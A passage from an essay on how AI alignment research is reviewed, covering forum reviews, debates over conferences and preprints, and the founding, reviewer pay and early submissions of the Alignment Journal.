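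This exchange is better than most conference rebuttals could be. The author corrected the reviewers, one of them admitted the mistake, and together they found a real question about probability behind it. But the review still contains the mistaken objection, and readers have to work through a long, technical thread to learn why it was wrong. An organizer of the LessWrong Review later agreed with Kokotajlo that the reviewers had described the post unfairly. Another user wanted the review itself included in that yearly process, but admitted they hadn't had time to review it thoroughly.

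### The second review, and what readers reward

The second review, of Abram Demski's "Learning Normativity", was mostly Perret's work. Demski wanted AI systems to learn norms from human feedback even when no piece of feedback is fully reliable, including feedback about how to interpret other feedback. His main example was language, which people learn without a perfect standard to copy. Shimi, Collman and Perret objected that language has no single correct use, since norms differ between journalism and fiction, and between genres of fiction. They also said the post did not show why its goals were critical for safety, although they noted that Demski had argued for this in a later post.

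These are useful comments on the framing. The reviewers were less thorough with the technical part, where Demski tested one proposed design against his requirements. They reported the conclusion, called the section confusing and suggested moving it to a separate post, but did not check the argument step by step.

Public review also has a drawback for authors. One commenter on the project pointed out that an author's friends will actually read a review on the forum, and feared that prominent criticism would discourage people from posting rough ideas. The commenter wanted reviewers to ask permission first. One reviewer agreed to notify authors, but thought anyone who publishes research on an open forum should value a thoughtful review.

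A year later, in *Mosaic and Palimpsests* (2022), written at the AI safety company Conjecture, Shimi had come to think that forum readers favor work that looks finished. He distinguishes research that fits a clear structure from the start ("mosaics") from research that keeps rewriting earlier attempts ("palimpsests"). He thinks mosaics get attention but polarize readers, so their authors often miss useful criticism. The forums encourage people to post work in progress, but in his experience this has not brought those posts much more karma or many more comments. He counts his own work among the neglected palimpsests, and names Paul Christiano as an exception who rewrites constantly and is widely read. If he is right about the general pattern, readers may pass over exploratory work that forums publish and a conference would reject.

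### Whether reviewers would catch the errors

The idea of a review process came up again in early 2023, when an organizer of the LessWrong Review reported that many people wanted one for alignment research. The organizer had hesitated to create anything official because the field was preparadigmatic and shared standards would be hard to set, which is also the usual argument against conferences. The organizer instead asked people to use the yearly LessWrong Review, for which users had nominated 88 alignment posts.

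Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, considered a lot of alignment work conceptually confused, or assertive where it should have argued. He wrote that reviewers could fix this only if they were "more epistemically competent than the post authors", which he did not expect. He predicted that they would repeat old disagreements about whether the work was worth doing and seldom examine the details. Academic referees, by contrast, mostly confirm briefly that a problem matters and then spend their effort on the execution. Shah also thought typical forum commenters did not know enough machine learning to judge the details of a paper in that field.

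Shah values detailed reviews because they help him judge how far to trust a result without checking everything himself. He had written several on the forum and gave authors more feedback in private. He guessed that publishing the private reviews would take perhaps ten times the work, because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and hold himself to a higher standard. Forum readers therefore see only some of experts' criticism.

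Collman replied that reviewers don't have to be better than authors, as long as they make different mistakes. Shah agreed that he had overstated the point, but still did not expect reviewers to catch the problems. The project's first review is evidence for both views. Collman found a flaw in Kokotajlo's reasoning about probability, although nothing suggests that he knew more than Kokotajlo about AI forecasting. But all three reviewers approved a review that misread Kokotajlo's central argument. Three people who work closely together may well make the same mistakes, and so may a forum's regular users.

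A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI had raised a related problem in an earlier thread. The researcher divided the field roughly into people who think like MIRI and everyone else, and claimed that the Alignment Forum mostly heard from the first group. In the researcher's view, neither group understood well why the other's work was useful, so their ratings of each other's work would mean little, but newcomers might believe them anyway. The researcher compared the plan to having biologists decide which physics papers to publish. Another commenter saw no harm in one school telling its own members which outside papers it found valuable. That seems right for a list of recommendations, but a ranking presented as the judgment of the whole field would repeat the fault that forum authors find in conferences.

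Forum reviewers can check details when they put in enough work. In 2023 Leon Lang, Lawrence Chan and Erik Jenner published a long review of Wentworth's research on natural abstractions, which starts from the hypothesis that many different minds would learn to use similar concepts. They separated the program's main claims, wrote formal proofs for several results, and criticized its progress, methods and relevance to alignment. This was the kind of scrutiny Shah had found lacking. Two years earlier, Wentworth had requested hostile reviews of a group of posts, including one on natural abstractions. A conference would have returned reviews within months, but they probably wouldn't have included new proofs. Seb Farquhar suggested in the 2023 thread that a journal could pay reviewers for careful work.

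### Posts written with AI

Language models make Dai's first step harder. Specialists can read everything in their field only if there isn't too much of it, and fluent prose used to be some evidence that an author had thought about the subject. In March 2025, LessWrong's moderators published a policy on AI-assisted writing that told authors to spend at least one minute per 50 words, or an hour on a 3,000-word post. It also told them not to include anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and not to write in the typical style of an AI assistant. The policy shifts some of the work of checking from readers back to authors, but moderators can't see how long an author spent and have to guess from the text.

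## Credibility, reach and a journal for conceptual work

Most people who read the Alignment Forum already work on alignment or follow it closely. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, argued on LessWrong in 2023 that researchers who publish only for this audience miss out on help from everyone else. He had urged several researchers outside academia to submit their work to machine learning venues. They told him they could already talk to everyone they wanted to reach, did not know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy. Krueger answered that they were ignoring people they had never met, some of whom might have valuable expertise and were starting to take AI risks seriously.

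He suggested that funders make grants conditional on work that outsiders can read and assess. He also disliked hearing people describe academic standards as hoops to jump through. He thought the standards had value for academics, but left the explanation for a longer discussion. He also made a suggestion he called cynical, that not publishing shields researchers from competition because newcomers have to go to them to learn the subject and nobody more skilled refutes their work or makes it obsolete.

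Commenters pointed out that anyone can read the Alignment Forum, while many journals charge for access. One thought it more likely that researchers exaggerate the burden of academic writing because they find it boring. Krueger replied that he was describing an effect, not accusing anyone of bad motives. A weaker version of his idea holds even if anyone can read the forum, because outsiders can't compete with work they can't follow. One commenter had shown forum articles to people in machine learning. Some assumed that an author they had never heard of was obscure for a reason. Others couldn't tell whether the work was right, because the author had not connected it to code or mathematics.

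David Manheim, who writes for both forums and peer-reviewed outlets, was harsher about quality. He thinks researchers easily convince themselves they are making progress with work that referees would quickly tear apart, either because someone else has already done it or because the author has not thought it through. He gave no examples, but the reviewer who found missing references and gaps in MIRI's paper on delays caught both kinds of fault.

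### Steven Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, agreed that somebody should explain alignment to machine learning researchers, but thought academics like Krueger were already doing it. He argued that for some projects, getting the results into a conference would halve the amount of research people do and share with other alignment researchers. The loss would be larger if the wish to publish changed what they studied, which is premise 4 of the argument against conference review.

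Byrnes also doubted that papers are a good way to reach specialists. Few conference papers have many readers, and a blog post without alignment jargon takes much less time to write. He had published no peer-reviewed papers on his alignment work in two years, but was confident that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than if he had spent his outreach time on papers. He sometimes read a neuroscientist's paper closely and then talked to the author, who would say he might be the first person to read it that closely, apart from referees and close collaborators.

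Manheim answered that Byrnes was unusually proactive and had a PhD, and that an early-career researcher with neither a degree nor a publication record would find it harder to get such conversations. He also thought Byrnes had misjudged the tradeoff, because the author does the work of writing a paper and other people get most of the benefit. Authors will therefore publish too little even if each of them judges their own interests correctly. This is a good reason for funders to pay for the writing, but it does not show that the paper has to go to a conference. Byrnes's estimate that conferences halve research output is a guess about some people and projects, not a measurement.

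### Speed and public trust

In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, several researchers defend the field's habits by citing the need for speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier "is like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that someone who expects artificial general intelligence within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently chose members for a new team, finds it much easier to take people he knows, because he would have to vet a stranger.

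In other interviews, Krueger says that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe", and Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. Saphra adds that safety is now extremely popular among students. Transformer also reports that natural language processing researchers are frustrated with newcomers to mechanistic interpretability (the study of the internal workings of neural networks) who ignore academic venues and reinvent existing methods.

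Hobbhahn's point is strong for tests of current models, which companies soon replace, but much weaker for conceptual work. A definition of agency meant to apply to future systems should not go out of date in three months, and if it does, it was probably a poor definition.

The article concludes that by avoiding peer review, the field has also given up the public trust that other scientists have. Its evidence is a Pew survey in which most American adults were confident that scientists act in the public interest, but the survey does not show that peer review is the reason for that confidence. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, which pays for much of the research the article criticizes.

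### Preprints as a middle way

Byrnes and Manheim agree that an author who puts a paper on arXiv gets something academics will read and cite, without waiting for referees. Manheim says the drawback is less feedback, so he suggests also submitting the paper to a journal and deciding after the reviews whether to continue. Adapting forum material for arXiv can still take a lot of work. Manheim had done it twice, and both times he rewrote and expanded the material heavily. Another user thought that submitting a post that already looked like a paper could take under an hour, but few posts look like papers.

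A recent rule makes arXiv less useful for conceptual work. Since October 31, 2025, its computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. A position paper argues for a view instead of reporting new results, so the rule affects conceptual researchers more than experimental ones. An author can still post a theorem immediately, but a prose argument that the field has framed a problem badly may have to pass peer review first, which removes the advantage of posting a preprint.

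Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has also limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. The cap will hardly affect conceptual researchers who write a few long papers a year, but it would hamper someone working full time to convert the best forum research into papers, an idea raised in the discussion of Krueger's post.

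### From Farquhar's proposal to the Alignment Journal

In 2023, Seb Farquhar proposed a journal with paid reviewers. He thought alignment researchers avoided existing venues because a four-month wait counted as fast, few reviewers knew the subject, many reviews showed little effort, and nobody had taught the researchers to write machine learning papers. His journal would reject unsuitable papers within a week and return first reviews within two weeks. Ideally, it would also run prediction markets on each paper's eventual impact and give more weight to reviewers who forecast well.

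Some people had told Farquhar that alignment researchers already got enough criticism from colleagues. He doubted it, because criticism from people who think differently is uncomfortable to receive and takes effort to give. Another commenter wanted funders to pay for reviews on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum instead, since a separate journal would divide readers' attention.

In 2026 Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced the Alignment Journal, which has several of the same features. The journal criticizes machine learning conferences for overemphasizing short-term capabilities and for relying on a restricted, rushed and poorly motivated pool of reviewers. It credits forums with speed and with deep scrutiny of a few papers, but says that work that isn't very popular often gets no deep expert review. This matches what Shimi and his colleagues heard when they asked for posts to review.

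The founders of the Alignment Journal chose to start with foundational research, meaning conceptual and theoretical work and experiments that inform it. The journal asks for claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". Editors will normally decline benchmark papers, and tests of a model's capabilities that make no theoretical or conceptual advance, without sending them to reviewers. The journal welcomes negative results, including failed attempts to formalize an idea if the author can state why they failed.

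A paper also has to be correct, offer insight and be the most valuable thing to read now for "at least some alignment researchers". The words "at least some" allow for the field's competing schools. A reviewer could recommend a paper on agent foundations while thinking that the approach will never make AI safer, provided that researchers in that school need to read it. Open Philanthropy's advisers, by contrast, were deciding where to put money.

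### How the journal finds and pays reviewers

The Alignment Journal's editors announce each paper publicly once it passes their first check, and any researcher can volunteer to review it or nominate someone else. This draws on the best part of Wei Dai's case for forums, that an unusual paper can reach the one specialist who sees its promise. Editors still judge whether volunteers have the expertise, and they normally invite at most one of the author's suggested reviewers. The journal is also developing a tool that uses language models to find suitable reviewers in neighboring fields, who may have no connection to the author through citations or colleagues.

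The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), a mainstream machine learning venue, reached a similar view of conference deadlines. It had reviewed all its papers in one yearly batch and found it was assigning reviewers by availability, not necessarily by expertise. In October it began accepting submissions year-round.

Under the tentative rules of the Alignment Journal, reviewers know who wrote a paper, but authors do not know who is reviewing it. The discussion is confidential, to encourage honesty and protect junior reviewers from reprisals. If the journal accepts the paper, it normally publishes the reviewers' names. If it rejects the paper, the authors may publish the discussion, but the reviewers stay anonymous. The founders acknowledge that a reviewer could therefore unfairly get a good paper rejected without anyone finding out who did it.

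They expect to pay about $500 to $2,000 per review. Their draft scale starts at $100 plus $20 per page, doubles that for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week before a four-week deadline. The reviewer who writes the reviewer abstract, a public guide to the accepted paper, gets $300 more. For a 20-page paper:

| | Standard review within three weeks | Excellent review within two weeks, plus reviewer abstract |
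|---|---|---|
| Base pay | $500 | $500 |
| Extra for quality | $0 | $500 |
| Extra for speed | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | $0 | $300 |
| **Total** | **$600** | **$1,500** |

On this scale, a reviewer earns more for an excellent review than for finishing early, which makes sense for conceptual papers that take time to understand. But someone has to decide which reviews are excellent, and the founders worry that editors will favor friends or that reviewers will suspect that praise pays better than criticism. Some reviewers, including many government employees, cannot accept payment at all. Payment also doesn't address Rohin Shah's doubt that reviewers would know enough to correct the authors.

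The founders tried a simpler version for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, the 2025 conference in the ILIAD series. They offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for the reviewer abstract. With 2.5 reviews per paper at an average of $300, plus the abstract, each paper cost about $850. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to respond after the conference. This is only weak evidence that payment works, because the conference also had deadlines and there was no unpaid group for comparison. When the founders described the trial, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked for their views on it.

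Reviewers may use AI, but must say whether they did. The journal may also commission an AI report, which reviewers would see only after submitting their own. The Alignment Journal describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, in which organizers gave each of 22,977 submissions one AI review. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews above human reviews on six of nine measures, and one of the biggest leads was in finding technical errors. The AI reviews were weak at judging novelty and significance, which are the hardest things to judge in a conceptual paper. Newer models may do better at this.

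### A conceptual paper under review

Abram Demski's "Communication & Trust", one of the ODYSSEY papers, addresses when a decision problem is a fair test of a theory, a question on which Wolfgang Schwarz and the proponents of functional decision theory could not agree. Demski works with updateless decision theory, under which, roughly, an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation. Demski asks when such an agent would trust its own theory enough not to rewrite itself.

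Daniel Herrmann's reviewer abstract begins with the definition of fairness. A problem seems unfair if it penalizes a decision procedure for anything other than the decisions it makes. Demski divides the world into the agent's interior, its boundary and its environment, and uses this division to state conditions for fairness. One theorem shows that in certain fair problems, an agent that believes it will follow its own advice never strictly prefers to modify itself. The other gives conditions under which that belief is self-fulfilling.

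Herrmann then lists the paper's drawbacks. The formalism is dense, the assumptions are strong, and readers who want surprising mathematics "may find the proofs anticlimactic". Demski also treats copies of an agent that see different things in a way that suits updateless and functional decision theory better than their rivals, which limits how well the framework can settle disputes between the two camps. Schwarz had made a similar complaint about functional decision theory, but Demski had admitted the limitation, and Herrmann could tell readers about it without rejecting the paper. Herrmann thinks that if researchers agreed on what makes a problem fair, they might be able to compare decision theories without assuming the answer.

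A reader learns much more from this than from an acceptance notice, and more quickly than from a forum thread. But the founders chose it as an example, so it may be better than most. Reviewer abstracts exist only for accepted papers, and authors may withdraw a paper if they cannot accept what the reviewer wrote. In such cases, editors will look for compromise wording, which could soften the criticism. The founders expected conflict over this at ODYSSEY but saw very little.

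### What the journal accepts so far

When the founders announced the journal, a commenter asked whether it would publish very speculative philosophy, including ideas that were not yet clear even to the author. One of the organizers replied that "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning", and that the journal could review a subject well only if it had a good editor for it. The organizer also said there was no point in starting a journal that excluded the work that mattered.

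The Alignment Journal later published a broader scope than this exchange suggested. It includes moral philosophy and metaethics, and a paper may consist of "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". Editors will decline essays that set out an agenda or a position without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. The journal therefore suits conceptual researchers who have worked out their ideas, but not those still at the stage Wentworth describes, when much of the case for a new framing rests on intuition.

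Even finished work may be awkward to submit, because the journal requires a preprint on arXiv or one of four other servers. If arXiv won't accept a position paper before peer review, its author can ask for an exception, and a philosopher can use PhilPapers, one of the other four. The journal also forbids authors to publish the same paper in another journal or a conference, so they have to commit it to a venue with no reputation yet.

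The journal's eight senior editors include Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, and Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Google DeepMind. A board this mixed may make it harder for one school to present its taste as the judgment of the field. The funding is less diverse. A pooled philanthropic fund for AI safety is paying for the first year, with more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so the journal still depends on donors close to the community it is meant to open up.

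On October 22, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that the journal had opened to everyone that month, after a period of inviting selected authors. At about that time, its website listed four papers under review and none published. Three contain theorems. One of these formally models an old worry from the forums, that an AI pursuing a slightly wrong version of human values could produce a catastrophe, and works out when it would happen. The fourth paper is a critical review of methods for controlling superintelligent AI. The editors were looking for nine reviewers in all and had found three, and two of the papers had none.
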